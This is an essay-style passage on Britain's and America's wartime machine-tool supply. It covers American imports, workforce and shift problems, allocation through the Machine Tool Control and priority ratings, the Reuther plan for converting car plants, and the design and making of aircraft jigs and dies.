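Imports rose from 7,765 tons in 1935 to 31,591 tons in 1937. Exports reached a record 24,122 tons in 1938, largely because of Soviet orders. The policy equipped factories quickly but made them dependent on foreign designs. For example, officials encouraged the new factories making Bristol aero-engines to make the fullest use of American special-purpose and high-production machines.

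### Output and American supplies

The British output figures for 1939 and 1940 are estimates.

| Year | British output, machines | American supplies to Britain, machines | American supplies as % of British output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 37,000 | 8,364 | 23 |
| 1940 | 62,000 | 33,111 | 53 |
| 1941 | 80,927 | 32,044 | 40 |
| 1942 | 95,788 | 24,023 | 25 |
| 1943 | 76,208 | 20,514 | 27 |

The United States provided 62 per cent of Britain's machine-tool imports by weight in 1939 and 95 per cent in 1941, according to *From Pearl Harbor to Victory in Europe*, a chapter of M. M. Postan's official history of British war production. Merchants who had dealt in German and Swiss machines became agents for American manufacturers where they could. When France fell in June 1940, the Ministry of Aircraft Production obtained many of the American machines the French had ordered.

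Britain needed American machine tools most when the United States had the fewest to spare. If the average American machine cost about $4,300 in 1940, as it had in 1938, American builders made roughly 100,000 machines in 1940 and sent about a third of them to Britain. By 1942 Britain was taking only about 8 per cent of American machine-tool output. American munitions output more than doubled before Pearl Harbor, and Hall and Wrigley (1956), in *Studies of Overseas Supply*, conclude that the largest single cause of the growth was British orders for machine tools, aircraft and tankers, together with British spending on American arms plants.

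In June 1941 the MP Richard Stokes complained that some of the American machines were very old and had arrived without tooling, and that equipping them would take months. Harold Macmillan, answering for the Ministry of Supply, said that British buyers had obtained standard equipment with the machines wherever possible (Hansard, 1941). He did not deny that old machines had arrived, but neither man said how many there were.

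Machine counts understate how much Britain depended on the United States. The import figures for 1940 and 1941 generally leave out cheap bench machines, while the British figure for 1942 includes many of them. British output rose 18 per cent by number between 1941 and 1942, but only 7 per cent by value when spare parts are included. British builders also had to keep exporting to the Soviet Union and other allies, so fewer of their machines reached British factories than the table suggests. Allowing for these problems, Hornby puts American supplies in 1940 and 1941 at close to half of British output, and possibly more. Imports then made up at least a third of all the machine tools Britain obtained.

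### Which machines Britain could not make for itself

The totals also don't show the large differences between types. The next table compares British output in 1942, its best year, with the most machines of each type that the United States sent in any one year, usually 1940 or 1941.

| Type | British output, 1942 | Peak annual imports from the United States | Imports as % of output |
|---|---|---|---|
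| Automatic lathes | 1,087 | 2,702 | 249 |
| Gear-cutting machines | 505 | 535 | 106 |
| Boring machines | 989 | 1,024 | Just over 100 |
| Grinders | 11,903 | About 11,000 | 92 |
| Milling machines | 10,196 | 6,807 | 67 |

Peak imports of turret lathes and vertical drills were about two to three times British output. For several types of machine, Britain depended on imports even more in 1940 and 1941, because its builders were making fewer of them than in 1942.

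Makers of fuzes, the devices that set off shells, relied on automatic lathes because a fuze contains many small turned parts. Hornby estimates that many fuze schemes got all their automatic lathes from the United States, as well as at least half of their machines of many other types. Aero-engine makers wanted many of the same machines.

Britain made more milling machines than it imported, but even so, several types came only from abroad. In 1941 officials listed more than twenty types of machine tool, from about twelve main groups, for which Britain depended entirely or almost entirely on imports. Nearly all were high-production machines. British factories could replace some of them with several simpler machines and more operators, but no British machine could do the work of the others.

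Britain imported some of these machines because manufacturers preferred them. British car and engine makers had organised their methods around American machines and often asked for them even when a British alternative existed. If Britain had to import anyway, it made sense to import the most efficient type. The 249 per cent figure for automatic lathes therefore reflects manufacturers' preferences as well as shortages at home, though in 1940 few of them had time to redesign their methods around other machines.

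### Where the extra British output came from

The 1935 census of production counted 123 machine-tool factories with 21,000 workers, half of whom worked in the ten largest factories. More than fifty other firms made machine tools as a sideline and added about a tenth to the industry's output. After years of weak trade, many of these businesses had idle space and machines. By the summer of 1939 the specialist firms had roughly doubled their output with only about 50 per cent more workers.

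Firms outside the trade, especially makers of textile machinery, also had spare capacity, and some had built machine tools before. These sideline producers increased their share of complete machines from about 8 per cent in 1935 to at least 15 per cent in 1939. Many more joined them during the war. The number of firms working mainly on machine tools rose from about 190 in 1939 to more than 330 by early 1942, when about 310 others were building complete machines as subcontractors.

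Established builders generally gave their subcontractors drawings and technical help, and the subcontractors promised to stop making the machines after the war. That promise addressed the fear of creating a competitor, which critics later attributed to Bullard in the United States.

Firms new to making machine tools contributed less than one would expect from how many there were. Hornby attributes about three-quarters of peak output to firms that had made machine tools before the war. *From Pearl Harbor to Victory in Europe* credits general engineering firms with about a third. The two groups probably overlap, since some general engineering firms were already making machine tools in 1939.

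As in the United States, the British government took on the risk that machines would go unsold. From the first weeks of the war it agreed to cover some builders' losses if they made machines ahead of orders. In June 1940 it extended this to builders who would produce faster than their recent average, without waiting for its small staff to review each firm's programme. By 1942 such agreements covered more than £10 million of machines a year, nearly a third of British output by value. Builders still bore the risk of losing money on the machines they sold.

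The state also bought machine tools and rented them to the builders. By the end of 1944 it had supplied just over 5,400, at a cost of a little over £4 million. This was equal to about 1.4 per cent of the number Britain made between 1940 and 1944. Builders bought some others themselves, but the figure suggests that a fairly small addition of plant was enough when firms already had usable machines and buildings. Hornby thinks these additions did more than their cost implies because officials directed them to the types in shortest supply.

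Only a few of the schemes needed new buildings. Automatic lathes received more of the money than any other type, but their output reached only about three times the 1935 level, while total machine-tool output grew more than fourfold. Britain had done little before 1940 to expand its capacity to make them.

Most of the growth required more workers.

| Date | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
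| 1935 | | | 21,000 |
| July 1941 | 40,540 | 3,760 | 44,300 |
| January 1942 | 49,230 | 8,500 | 57,730 |
| September 1942 | 53,800 | 11,900 | 65,700 |
| March 1943 | 54,800 | 13,800 | 68,600 |

The 1935 figure covers only the specialist factories, so the real increase was somewhat smaller than the increase in the table. Hornby gives a peak of 64,000 in one passage, but the higher figure comes from his more detailed count. Britain made roughly one machine per worker in 1935 and one and a half in 1942. Longer hours, larger batches and the growing number of cheap machines explain part of that gain.

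The workforce peaked in early 1943, although builders made a fifth fewer machines that year than in 1942. The value of their output, including parts, fell by only 8 per cent, so the average machine was probably larger or more complicated.

### Skilled workers

At the end of 1940 a committee examined 250 of the main firms and found that skilled workers made up 45 per cent of their labour. Apprentices and boys were another 25 per cent, and women only 4 per cent. (A count in March 1942 put skilled workers at 62 per cent, presumably on a wider definition, because the firms had been taking on less skilled people in the meantime.)

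The committee decided that the trade could not spare any of its skilled workers. Most firms were small and built machines in small batches, which made it hard to divide a job into simple operations. They also had bombed machinery to repair. Any additional workers would therefore have to be mainly semi-skilled, many of them women.

In firms with fewer than 500 workers, 50 to 55 per cent were skilled and less than 1 per cent were women, while in the largest firm, which had more than 2,000 workers, 29 per cent were skilled and 16 per cent were women. Larger batches probably explain much of the difference, but custom must have played a part, because other firms soon employed many more women. By March 1943 women were 20 per cent of the workforce, though Hornby found some of the older firms "remarkably conservative".

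Government priorities had made the shortage worse. In the summer of 1940 aircraft work took precedence over almost everything, and some aircraft contractors hoarded skilled workers. *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, an earlier chapter of Postan's history, records that machine-tool production was one of the branches of industry that faced dangerous delays as a result. The government did not add machine tools to its priority list until January 1941.

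### Why second shifts added so little

British tool builders normally worked a single shift, and only a few had changed this by the end of 1939. In September 1940 about half of 242 major firms ran a second shift, but it was usually small. No more than 30 per cent of the industry's machines ran for more than one shift, compared with an average of about 55 per cent in large private munitions factories and 65 per cent in the state-owned ordnance factories.

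American officials inspected the British industry in October 1941 and found that many firms had no second shift, and that existing second shifts usually ran only a small part of the plant. The officials approved of the arrangements in only a few firms. Their findings supported a view already common in the United States that Britain could ask for fewer American machines if it used its own tool-building capacity properly.

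The British builders worked this way mainly because they could not find enough skilled and semi-skilled workers for a full second shift. Much of their work also needed precision, and carrying it on through two shifts caused problems. They made such a variety of parts that they could rarely keep a whole set of machines busy, so many used the second shift mainly to make whichever parts were holding up assembly.

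American experience supports them on the last point. In May 1941 American tool builders ran no larger a share of their machines on extra shifts and gave the same reason, though the share may have risen by October.

The inspectors were still right that there was unused capacity. If 30 per cent of the machines ran a full second shift, raising that to the ordnance factories' 65 per cent would have added about 27 per cent to total machine-hours. Progress was slow. Forty per cent of British firms still had no second shift in April 1942, and 25 per cent had none at the end of the year. Hornby reckons that even after these improvements the additional shifts contributed no more than 20 per cent of machine-hours and perhaps only 10 per cent of output. The lower share of output is plausible because the trade relied heavily on fitters to scrape and align parts by hand, and running the machines longer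 did not get that work done.

### The six factories that Britain did not build

By the end of 1940 many established firms seemed to be near their limit. The Machine Tool Control, the government office that regulated the supply of machine tools, planned six new state-owned factories, to be run by private firms, that would add £2.5 million of machine tools. Officials worked on the details in January and February 1941, but dropped the scheme in April and relied instead on more subcontracting and on enlarging existing works. The industry eventually got only one factory of this kind.

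The decision looks reasonable. If the £2.5 million was an annual figure, the six factories would have added about 7 per cent to the industry's 1942 output. Whole factories for aircraft work took 12 to 18 months to complete, so at that rate the six would have started production between the spring and autumn of 1942, around the time demand peaked. Like the new American plants, they would have needed machine tools and skilled workers before they could start, and a subcontractor usually had both already.

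Enlarging an existing works could also be slow, for other reasons. In June 1940 a parliamentary committee criticised the delay in expanding one machine-tool factory. Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Supply, explained that the government and the company had taken a long time to agree terms, but that they had recast the scheme on a short-term basis and work was under way (Hansard, 1940). Morrison would not say what the disagreement had been about, but the bargaining had clearly held up the scheme.

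### How Britain avoided a shortage of shell lathes

Shell production went much better because the War Office began designing the machinery in 1936. A shell starts as a hot steel billet, which a press forges into a hollow shape. Lathes then cut the body to size, another machine cuts the screw thread for the fuze, and a press fixes a copper band around the body to grip the gun's rifling. In 1936 British factories planned to do most of the cutting on general-purpose lathes, and their methods were far behind Germany's.

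The War Office bought German forging presses as a stopgap and asked the steel-tube maker Stewarts & Lloyds to develop a better plant. The first new plant was running trials by 1938. The original target was 180 forgings an hour, but later plants for the 25-pounder field gun and the 3.7-inch anti-aircraft gun averaged at least 300. Britain put up 42 of the new plants between 1939 and 1942 and sent seven to the United States.

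The War Office also worked with a few engineering firms on special lathes for machining the forgings. Machine-tool makers showed little interest at first, so firms outside the trade did much of the development. A complete set of special lathes for medium shells was on order in 1938. Only two of the types were direct adaptations of ordinary lathes.

Thirty-eight firms made the twelve main types of machine for medium shells. Nineteen of them, which did not normally build machine tools, supplied much more than half of the machines. British firms met the whole requirement, even though output of medium shells rose above two million a month. For the larger 4.5-inch and 6-inch shells, a Canadian engineering firm adapted the British designs, and Canada supplied more than 2,000 machines, including most of the special lathes.

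The early start was essential because the War Office needed about two years to move from general-purpose lathes to orders for a complete set of special machines. If it had begun in September 1939 at the same pace, it could not have placed those orders until late 1941, and production would have come later still. In the meantime, factories would have used general-purpose lathes that other programmes needed.

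Shells also suited this approach unusually well. One department controlled the design and could calculate fairly directly how many machines a given number of shells required, and general engineering firms could build the machines. The approach was harder to apply to other munitions. Six firms, three of them textile-machinery makers, produced all the special gun-making machines built in Britain, yet the United States may have supplied at least 30 per cent of the gun-turning lathes. Britain made only about half of its machinery for small-arms ammunition, although two British firms specialised in it.

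### Making substitutes for American machines

Britain was slower to copy the standard high-production machines it imported. Before the war, officials had encouraged firms to develop precision machines for making gauges and tooling, and by the middle of the war Britain was making more of these. They took great skill to build but were needed only in small numbers. Factories needed automatics and similar machines at once, and builders had little spare capacity to design or produce types they had never made.

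In 1941, as American supplies became harder to get, the Machine Tool Control arranged for British firms to make substitutes for some American designs, including gear cutters and specialised milling machines. By December 1942 British firms were making about 66 machines a month of major types new to the country. They planned to raise this to 250 a month, with direct substitutes for at least fourteen American types, including five kinds of automatic.

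Sixty-six machines a month is about 800 a year, compared with the 24,000 that the United States was supplying. Even 250 a month would have replaced only about 15 per cent of the American machines Britain received in 1943. The programme allowed Britain to reduce some of its orders, but most of the output came after demand had peaked.

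## How scarce machine tools were shared out and existing ones put to use

In 1940 and 1941 neither the United States nor Britain could build or import enough machine tools for all its programmes, so both governments had to decide which factory got each machine. They could also look for machines already installed in idle factories or in those that made cars or typewriters.

### Why ranking the programmes leaves machines idle

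Serving the most important programmes first is a poor way to share out scarce machines when a factory needs several types of machine and one of them is missing.

Suppose an engine plant and a gun plant are each to make 100 units a month. The engine plant ranks higher.

| | Lathes | Milling machines | Gear grinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine plant needs | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Gun plant needs | 25 | 15 | 0 |
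| Builders can deliver | 50 | 30 | 6 |

If the engine plant gets everything it asks for, it receives 40 lathes, 20 milling machines and all six grinders. Six grinders are enough for only 60 engines a month, and that output uses only 24 of the lathes and 12 of the milling machines. The gun plant gets the remaining ten lathes and ten milling machines and makes 40 guns. Of the 86 machines, 28 stand idle.

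If an official gives the engine plant only the 24 lathes and 12 milling machines that match its six grinders, it still makes 60 engines. The gun plant can then have all the machines it needs, and makes 100 guns instead of 40.

The engine plant's managers would object that they will need the other lathes as soon as their last four grinders arrive. If the grinders are due next week, they have a good case, because moving an installed lathe takes time. If the grinders are due in six months, holding the lathes for them means making 360 fewer guns. To choose well, the official has to know which machines each plant has, which it lacks and when those will arrive, and in 1940 neither government had that information.

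### American priorities

The United States first allocated machine tools through preference ratings, which the Army and Navy Munitions Board introduced in the summer of 1940. The army or navy gave a contract a rating, from A-1 down to A-10, and the contractor attached it to its orders for machine tools. The toolbuilder then had to fill higher-rated orders first, regardless of what it had promised other customers.

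So many contracts soon carried an A-1 rating that the board had to split it into ten grades, A-1-a to A-1-j. In June 1942 the government added a higher series, AA-1 to AA-4, with AAA for emergencies. High ratings multiplied because every procurement office wanted its own work done first and gave up nothing by assigning them. A rating set an order's place in the queue, but nobody had to check whether builders could fill all the top-rated orders. A builder that can make 100 lathes a month but has 300 top-rated orders cannot use the rating to choose among them.

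Ratings also did not help with the problem of half-equipped factories. In the example, all the engine plant's orders would have the same high rating, including those for the 16 lathes it could not yet use.

Small firms had a further problem, which the Senate Select Committee on Small Business described during the Korean War, when the government again used priorities. They needed the right machine tools to bid for a defence contract, but could not get them without one. Pool orders did not solve this, because the final user still needed a contract to claim a machine.

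The main effect of export control was to let Washington choose between foreign customers. From 2 July 1940 anyone exporting machine tools needed a government licence, and in October Congress let the president take over machines that had been refused one. Britain continued to get licences on a large scale, since it received about as many American machines in 1941 as in 1940. After Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet Union became one of the favoured customers, and the United States sent it thousands of machine tools, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*.

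By 1942 officials were moving from preference ratings to fixed shares of output. A list of orders from the War Production Board (1942) separates the "P" orders, which gave manufacturers preference ratings, from the "E" orders, which regulated the distribution of equipment, including machine tools and cutting tools. Order E-1-b, which took effect in May 1942, required a machine tool builder to reserve three-quarters of its monthly output for contractors to the armed services and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships. The rest went to foreign buyers and essential civilian industry.

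Fixed shares stopped one group of buyers from taking everything by raising its priority ratings, and gave the allies a more dependable supply. But a percentage is a crude rule when programmes need different mixtures of machines. If the gun plant in the example were guaranteed a share of the gear grinders, which it had no use for, the engine plant would make fewer engines unless the two could trade.

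### The British Machine Tool Control

Britain gave a single office the job of sharing out machine tools. The Ministry of Supply had a machine-tool adviser from June 1939, and he became Controller once war began. An order of October 1939 required everyone who made, sold, bought, kept or used machine tools to follow the ministry's directions about them. This gave the ministry nearly complete legal control, but the office had only 33 headquarters staff in January 1940, and they knew very little about what the country needed.

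Hornby reports that in the first months of the war officials did not know how total demand for machine tools was split between the army, navy and air force. They could see full order books and departments competing for any machines released by a cancelled export, and they settled the worst conflicts one at a time.

They knew little about the machines already in factories either. In April 1940 an MP asked for a survey of the machines available for war work and the number running on each shift. Leslie Burgin, the Minister of Supply, refused, saying that it would mean sending questionnaires to many thousands of firms about hundreds of thousands of machines, and that the types varied too much for the totals to mean anything (Hansard (1940)). A simple total would indeed have been of little use, but Burgin also said that his department already had the information it needed, which is hard to reconcile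 with Hornby's account.

In June 1940 the Control made its first determined effort to get estimates of demand from the departments, which took until the end of the year to produce them and soon revised them. They wanted about 90,000 metalworking machines for 1941, costing well over £80 million, or nearly £900 each. British builders' output that year averaged only about £500 a machine, even with spare parts included. Higher American prices may explain some of the difference, but the departments also seem to have wanted larger or more complicated machines than most of those British builders were making.

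An Inter-Service Committee, chaired by the Controller and with members from each production department, met at least every ten days to settle competing claims. At first its members knew only a limited amount about their own departments' needs. Later most of them were directors of machine tools who had already examined every request before bringing it to the committee. They could consider whether a particular machine would bring a particular factory into production, which a ranking does not show. Very few disputes had to go to higher authority.

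The Ministry of Aircraft Production was slower to cooperate. When it appointed a director of machine tools in November 1940, it gave him wider powers than his counterparts had, and for a time it insisted on checking for itself how aircraft firms used their machines. It began to cooperate in 1941.

From December 1940 a firm needed a licence to buy a machine tool. The Control introduced licensing by circular and did not issue an order specifically authorising it until April 1943. Each licence named the manufacturer the buyer had to use, so a firm could no longer place the same order with several builders and take whichever machine came first. Licensing also gave the Control its first full picture of current orders.

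Licensing did not greatly reduce demand. The Control rejected applications for 8,000 machines in 1942, 6,288 in 1943 and 2,727 in 1944. The 1942 figure was equal to about 7 per cent of the machines Britain made or received from the United States that year. Some firms presumably did not apply because they expected a refusal, so these figures understate the effect.

Checks on how firms used their machines saved more. Hornby dates the first checks to September 1940 in one passage and late 1941 in another, so they may have begun on a small scale. Investigators asked whether a firm had chosen the right type of machine or requested too many, how many hours it ran the ones it had, and whether another factory in the region could already do the work. Hornby says that insisting on a more suitable machine often raised the efficiency of production by as much as 50 per cent. He doesn't say how officials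 measured this, and it can't have applied to every scheme, but even a much smaller gain across many factories would have been worth thousands of machines.

The Control sent teams of planning engineers to study the manufacture of important products, including the Hispano-Suiza aircraft cannon. Each engineer specialised in one kind of operation, such as milling or grinding. The teams reviewed the factory's layout and sequence of operations, and their reports led departments to move misplaced contracts, simplify firms' programmes and shift equipment between contractors. The Control could never find nearly enough engineers for this work.

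From September 1941 it also lent factories staff from the Emergency Machine Tool Utilisation Corps, which had about 120 demonstrators and operators recruited from the machine-tool trade and divided into about 40 squads. In 1943 they trained workers and started up new machines at some 130 important factories, staying for up to three months.

To do this work, the Control had built up a headquarters staff of more than 650 by April 1943, nearly twenty times as many as in January 1940. Its regional staff grew from 8 in June 1940 to over 160 at the end of 1942. Part of the growth came about because the Control also took on small tools, gauges and electrical equipment.

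By the end of 1941 the Control had fairly complete information on what each builder was making, and it could move a firm from one type of machine to another as needs changed. It also used this information to cut the number of competing designs, and by the end of 1943 builders had dropped more than 100 of them.

The Control's main failure was that it became effective so late. The Ministry of Supply's largest demand for machine tools came before the end of 1940, when the Control had no reliable estimates and had only just begun licensing. Hornby considers it effective in 1942, by which time American deliveries to Britain had fallen by a quarter. The delay was largely due to a lack of information and staff, since the legal powers had existed from the second month of the war.

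The Admiralty prepared earlier, appointing an engineer rear admiral in November 1939 to examine every request for machine tools from its own departments and contractors. Hornby credits the admiral's small section with securing the machines for both torpedoes and Oerlikon guns. The evidence supports this better for torpedoes, since the Oerlikon programme was still short of machines at the end of 1942.

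### Reuther's plan for 500 aircraft a day

In the United States, car makers owned the largest stock of machine tools outside the arms industry. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, proposed using these tools to build aircraft. Philip Murray, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the union's parent federation, sent the plan to President Roosevelt. *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (1940) contains the plan's text and some of the official correspondence.

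Reuther argued that the car industry was using only half its capacity, because it worked hard for a few months after each new model came out and then slowed down or stopped. Nash could have made its whole year's output in fewer than 50 working days at full capacity. Even at the height of the season, Chevrolet's two engine plants were making only 347 of a possible 470 engines an hour. If the companies spread production evenly over the year, they could give up whole lines of machines without selling fewer cars.

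Reuther's plan was to refit those lines instead of waiting for new factories full of new machines. Skilled workers would make the dies, jigs and fixtures for one design of fighter, and tool builders would supply a few special machines. A nine-member board, with three members each from government, management and labour, would survey every plant and divide the work of making parts among them. An idle car factory in Detroit would assemble the engines, and cheap hangars at airports would hold the final assembly lines. Reuther claimed that this would produce 500 fighters a day after six months, while new plants would need at least eighteen months to start.

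The plan depended on toolmakers as much as on machines. Reuther counted about 5,000 unemployed tool and die makers in the car industry and another 2,500 who had moved to ordinary production jobs. One General Motors die shop, which he called the largest in the world, had 1,400 toolmakers at the peak of the 1940 season and 175 in December. He estimated that the industry could release 12,000 to 15,000 skilled people if it delayed its next models by six months. That was more than a quarter of the machine-tool builders' 1939 workforce.

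The car companies were about to start tooling for their 1942 models. On 30 December Jerome Frank, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Roosevelt that he and several other officials had questioned Reuther for hours and been greatly impressed. Frank asked the president to see Reuther soon, and warned that the companies would begin work on the new models within weeks.

### The replies

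Roosevelt told reporters that the plan was under serious study, according to the Auckland Star (1940), though Time said he gave it a polite brush-off. The Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941) carried an Associated Press dispatch quoting defence production experts who called the plan impractical. They said there were too few machine tools, new or old, and too little aluminium, and that many car plants already had other defence work.

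The union collected the press objections, some of them about machines, in a file that also holds a radio talk by Reuther (1940, in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*). The New York Times reported that a typical car engine gave about 100 horsepower and a combat aircraft engine 1,000 to 2,000, at a far lower weight per horsepower, so the machines would need complete rebuilding, down to their bases. It also said that the car makers' forging hammers struck a 12,000-pound blow, but aircraft-engine parts needed 40,000 pounds.

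Reuther's best argument was that General Motors was already making some of the most difficult parts of its Allison aircraft engine in a Cadillac plant, partly on retooled Cadillac machines. This showed that some car machinery could make aircraft engine parts, but not how much of it could.

Business Week made a stronger objection, that machining was only a small part of the work of building an aircraft. It estimated that a fighter took about 16,000 hours of labour. Building 500 a day would therefore take 8 million hours a day, or a million people working eight hours each. Reuther had pointed to at least 100,000 unemployed car workers. So even if every idle machine had been suitable, there was too little labour to meet the target. Mass production would have reduced the hours, but hardly by enough within six months.

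The government also wanted bombers more than fighters. In a public debate with Reuther in March 1942, Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, said that the armed services needed 35 to 40 types of aircraft. He added that Reuther's plan called for more of a single fighter than President Roosevelt now wanted of all types in 1943. Reuther replied that the country should have standardised on fewer types. In the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* (1942), Wilson also complains that very few of the big body presses could make wings and fuselages.

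But in April 1941 American Machinist reported that the plan had been "definitely rejected" because it treated the car industry as one firm, parcelled out work semi-compulsorily and gave labour a part in running the industry. The journal did not give engineering as the reason. Curtiss (1941), a Trotskyist writer hostile to the car makers, quotes the passage, but the journal served the machine-tool trade and had no reason to make the car industry look bad.

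The companies therefore went ahead with the 1942 models. Reuther said in the debate that Alfred Sloan of General Motors had offered to give up the 1943 models instead. Reuther called the offer an idle gesture because it would have released the toolmakers a year too late. He also said that some companies' die shops had stood idle while others had more work than they could handle. Postponing the 1942 models could have put several thousand more toolmakers on arms work in early 1941, though it would not have produced 500 fighters a day. The government could have ordered the postponement without adopting the rest of the plan.

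### How many machines could be reused

In the debate, Reuther said that retooled car machines could have done the work of 85 per cent of the machines in the plant where Ford made Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines. He had gone through a list of the plant's machines to reach that figure. Joseph Geschelin, a technical editor who had visited the car and engine plants, disagreed. He said that the car machines and the aircraft-engine machines shared little more than their names, and that Chevrolet's crankshaft lathe could not turn the crankshaft of an Allison or a Pratt & Whitney engine. Reuther conceded the point about the crankshaft lathe, since the one for aircraft engines had to swing a larger part, and counted it in the other 15 per cent.

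If his figure was right, an engine factory with 2,500 machines would have needed only 375 new ones. That would have greatly reduced the load on the tool builders, who Reuther said could then have concentrated on the special machines. But the factory might not have started production much sooner, because it could not start without the types that car plants lacked, such as crankshaft lathes, and these were likely to be among the slowest to get.

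Reuther had also exaggerated how slow the alternative would be. He told his radio audience that the new Ford and Packard engine factories would produce nothing until the autumn of 1942. Time magazine expected Ford's factory to start production around August 1941, although even on the most hopeful forecast it would make only 4,500 engines by the middle of 1942.

Conversion began in earnest after Pearl Harbor, and the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942. Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, told a meeting of trade editors that month that there was no time left in 1942 to install large numbers of new machines, so the country had to get more from the ones it had. The War Production Board's transcript of the meeting, *Converting Industry* (1942), gives examples of small firms that had already converted. A maker of orange squeezers had switched to gauges,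 and a maker of hair curlers to clamps for aircraft factories. These were simple products, and the examples do not show how many of the firms' machines were useful for war work.

The share of machines that a plant could reuse depended heavily on the product. By Continental's count, more than 90 per cent of its machines for tank engines were old ones. Reuther said Edsel Ford had told him that the Lincoln car-engine line could supply about 90 per cent of the equipment for Ford's new tank engine. For aero-engines, Reuther's figure was 85 per cent, but the British investigation of 1938 found that very little car-engine plant would do. The two may have applied different tests, since Reuther counted machines that new tooling could adapt, whether or not they would do the job efficiently. If Wilson was right, the car makers' presses were even less useful for airframes.

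Conversion was also expensive. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* says that the government paid almost 90 per cent of the cost of expanding the aircraft industry and converting car plants to aircraft work, and that the new capacity was almost complete within a year of Pearl Harbor. That figure covers both new and converted factories, so it does not show how much the old machines contributed.

### Idle and second-hand machines

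Thousands of smaller firms had machines they could no longer use because the government had cut off their materials. Nelson told the editors that he heard too many complaints from owners of idle machinery, and that these owners should find an arms contractor who needed it. He thought every large manufacturer could produce more by subcontracting, and that many had avoided it because it was difficult. Subcontracting a machine's time avoided the cost and delay of moving it, but the contractor had to teach the small firm to work to much finer tolerances.

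The government could instead take a machine from its owner and give it to someone else, using the power to requisition machinery that Congress gave the president in October 1941. In August 1942 the Surplus Record, a trade paper for dealers in used machinery, complained that some firms were holding on to critical tools while war contractors searched the country for them. According to the paper, officials would not seize machines from certain powerful owners for fear of Congress, but readily put pressure on small manufacturers with a single idle tool. The paper named no firms, and its advertisers sold such machines. Even so, its account fits owners' incentives, since anyone who gave up a lathe in 1942 could not expect to replace it until the war was over.

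## How jigs, fixtures and dies were designed and made

An aircraft factory that had all its machine tools still needed thousands of jigs, fixtures and dies for each type of aircraft. Mensforth (1946), in *Airframe Production*, estimated that a British airframe had 5,000 to 10,000 parts that needed their own tooling, with an average of at least two tools each. Mensforth was vice-chairman of Westland Aircraft and got his data from the industry and the Ministry of Aircraft Production. The tooling for one type, fighter or bomber, cost £1 million to £3 million. By the time the first production aircraft flew, the firm had spent at least three times as much on toolmaking as on manufacture.

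These figures are not quite consistent. At Mensforth's average of about £25 per tool, even £1 million would buy 40,000 tools, at least twice the number needed at two per part. Either many parts needed more than two tools, or the totals include duplicate sets for several factories.

### From the drawing to an approved part

Each part's tooling went through the steps below in order. But an aircraft had thousands of parts, so toolmakers could be finishing the dies for one while designers were still drawing another.

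| Step | Who did it | What it waited for | What could overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of drawings | Designers and draughtsmen | Design decisions, often test flights of the prototype | All later steps, for parts already drawn |
| Choice of processes | Production engineers | The part's drawing and the planned output | Drawing of other parts |
| Tool design | Jig and tool draughtsmen | The choice of process | Ordering steel and castings |
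| Toolmaking | Toolmakers, in the firm's own tool room or outside | A tool drawing or template, and a free toolmaker | Construction of the factory |
| Installation and alignment | Fitters and inspectors | The finished jig, a floor to stand it on and a master reference | Toolmaking for small parts |
| Trial parts | Machine operators and inspectors | Tools, machines and the right material | Toolmaking for other sections of the aircraft |
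| Correction | Toolmakers and draughtsmen | Inspection of the trial parts | Trials of other tools |

The drawings alone took 100,000 to 200,000 hours of engineering for a fighter and up to half a million for the largest bombers. Half a million hours would keep a staff of 200 busy for about a year at 50 hours a week. Mensforth thought British design staffs were undoubtedly too small, and that making them about a quarter larger would have shortened development substantially.

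Designers were also in a hurry to fly the prototype, so early drawings often lacked detail. Workers in the experimental shop altered a part until it fitted, and the factory then copied that part without correcting the drawing. The uncorrected drawing caused trouble as soon as anyone tried to make tools from it.

For curved surfaces, firms borrowed a shipbuilders' method called lofting. Draughtsmen drew the shape at full size on sheet metal, and the firm copied the lines on to other sheets, photographically or by contact, to make templates. A toolmaker could cut a die or a gauge straight from a template. He could also set several templates in a row, fill the gaps with plaster to make a solid model of the surface, and mould a press tool from that. Lofting therefore saved the tool designer some work and avoided the measurement errors that each redrawing could introduce.

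Production engineers then decided how to make each part, and a poor decision could waste a lot of toolmaking. Early in the war, some firms tried to drill full-sized holes separately in two parts to be riveted together. The holes often failed to line up because the material varied and the plating crept during riveting. Most firms switched to drilling one part and using its holes to guide the drill through the other, which needed less exact tooling.

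To make a drill jig or a small die, a toolmaker cut the steel on general-purpose machines, hardened it, ground it to its final size and fitted the pieces together. The big assembly jigs were more like structural steelwork. Builders tried iron castings and bolted sections, but Mensforth concluded that a self-contained frame of welded steel was best for most purposes. Hornby notes that some of the larger jigs had to be embedded in concrete in the factory floor. These jigs could not be installed until the building was ready, and they were hard to move afterwards.

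Alignment was a substantial task because the jig had to hold the points where a wing bolts to a fuselage in the correct relative positions, and those points might be more than 20 feet apart. Aluminium expands about twice as much as steel, so if the workshop warms by 20°F, a 20-foot aluminium structure expands about 0.03 inch more than its steel jig. Designers could allow for this by leaving one end of the structure some freedom to move.

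Several factories might build the same wing, so British firms made stiff copies of the main attachment points and used them to set every jig to the same positions. They also developed optical instruments that could detect an error of 0.010 inch at 50 feet. American firms built "tooling docks", frames up to about 70 feet long in which fitters could measure any point on a jig from fixed axes.

A finished tool could still make bad parts. For example, sheet metal springs back a little after a press bends it, so the toolmaker may have to bend it too far and make trial parts to find out by how much. Early in the war British firms learned to test tools thoroughly before releasing them for production. Mensforth recommended testing all the tools for a sub-assembly together with its assembly jig, because parts that pass inspection singly may not fit each other. But one late tool can then hold up the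 whole trial.

In Britain, a parent firm often helped other firms (daughter firms) to build its design. Mensforth considered it essential for a daughter firm to start production at least five or six months after the parent, presumably so that the parent could correct its drawings and tools first. The US War Department had wanted manufacturers to get some tooling experience in peacetime. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the department had sought approval since 1927 for "educational orders", small production contracts for items likely to be scarce in a war. A company that had tooled up for a small batch would at least have discovered the difficulties before they could delay a large one.

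### Why the shortage of tools came just before the first aircraft

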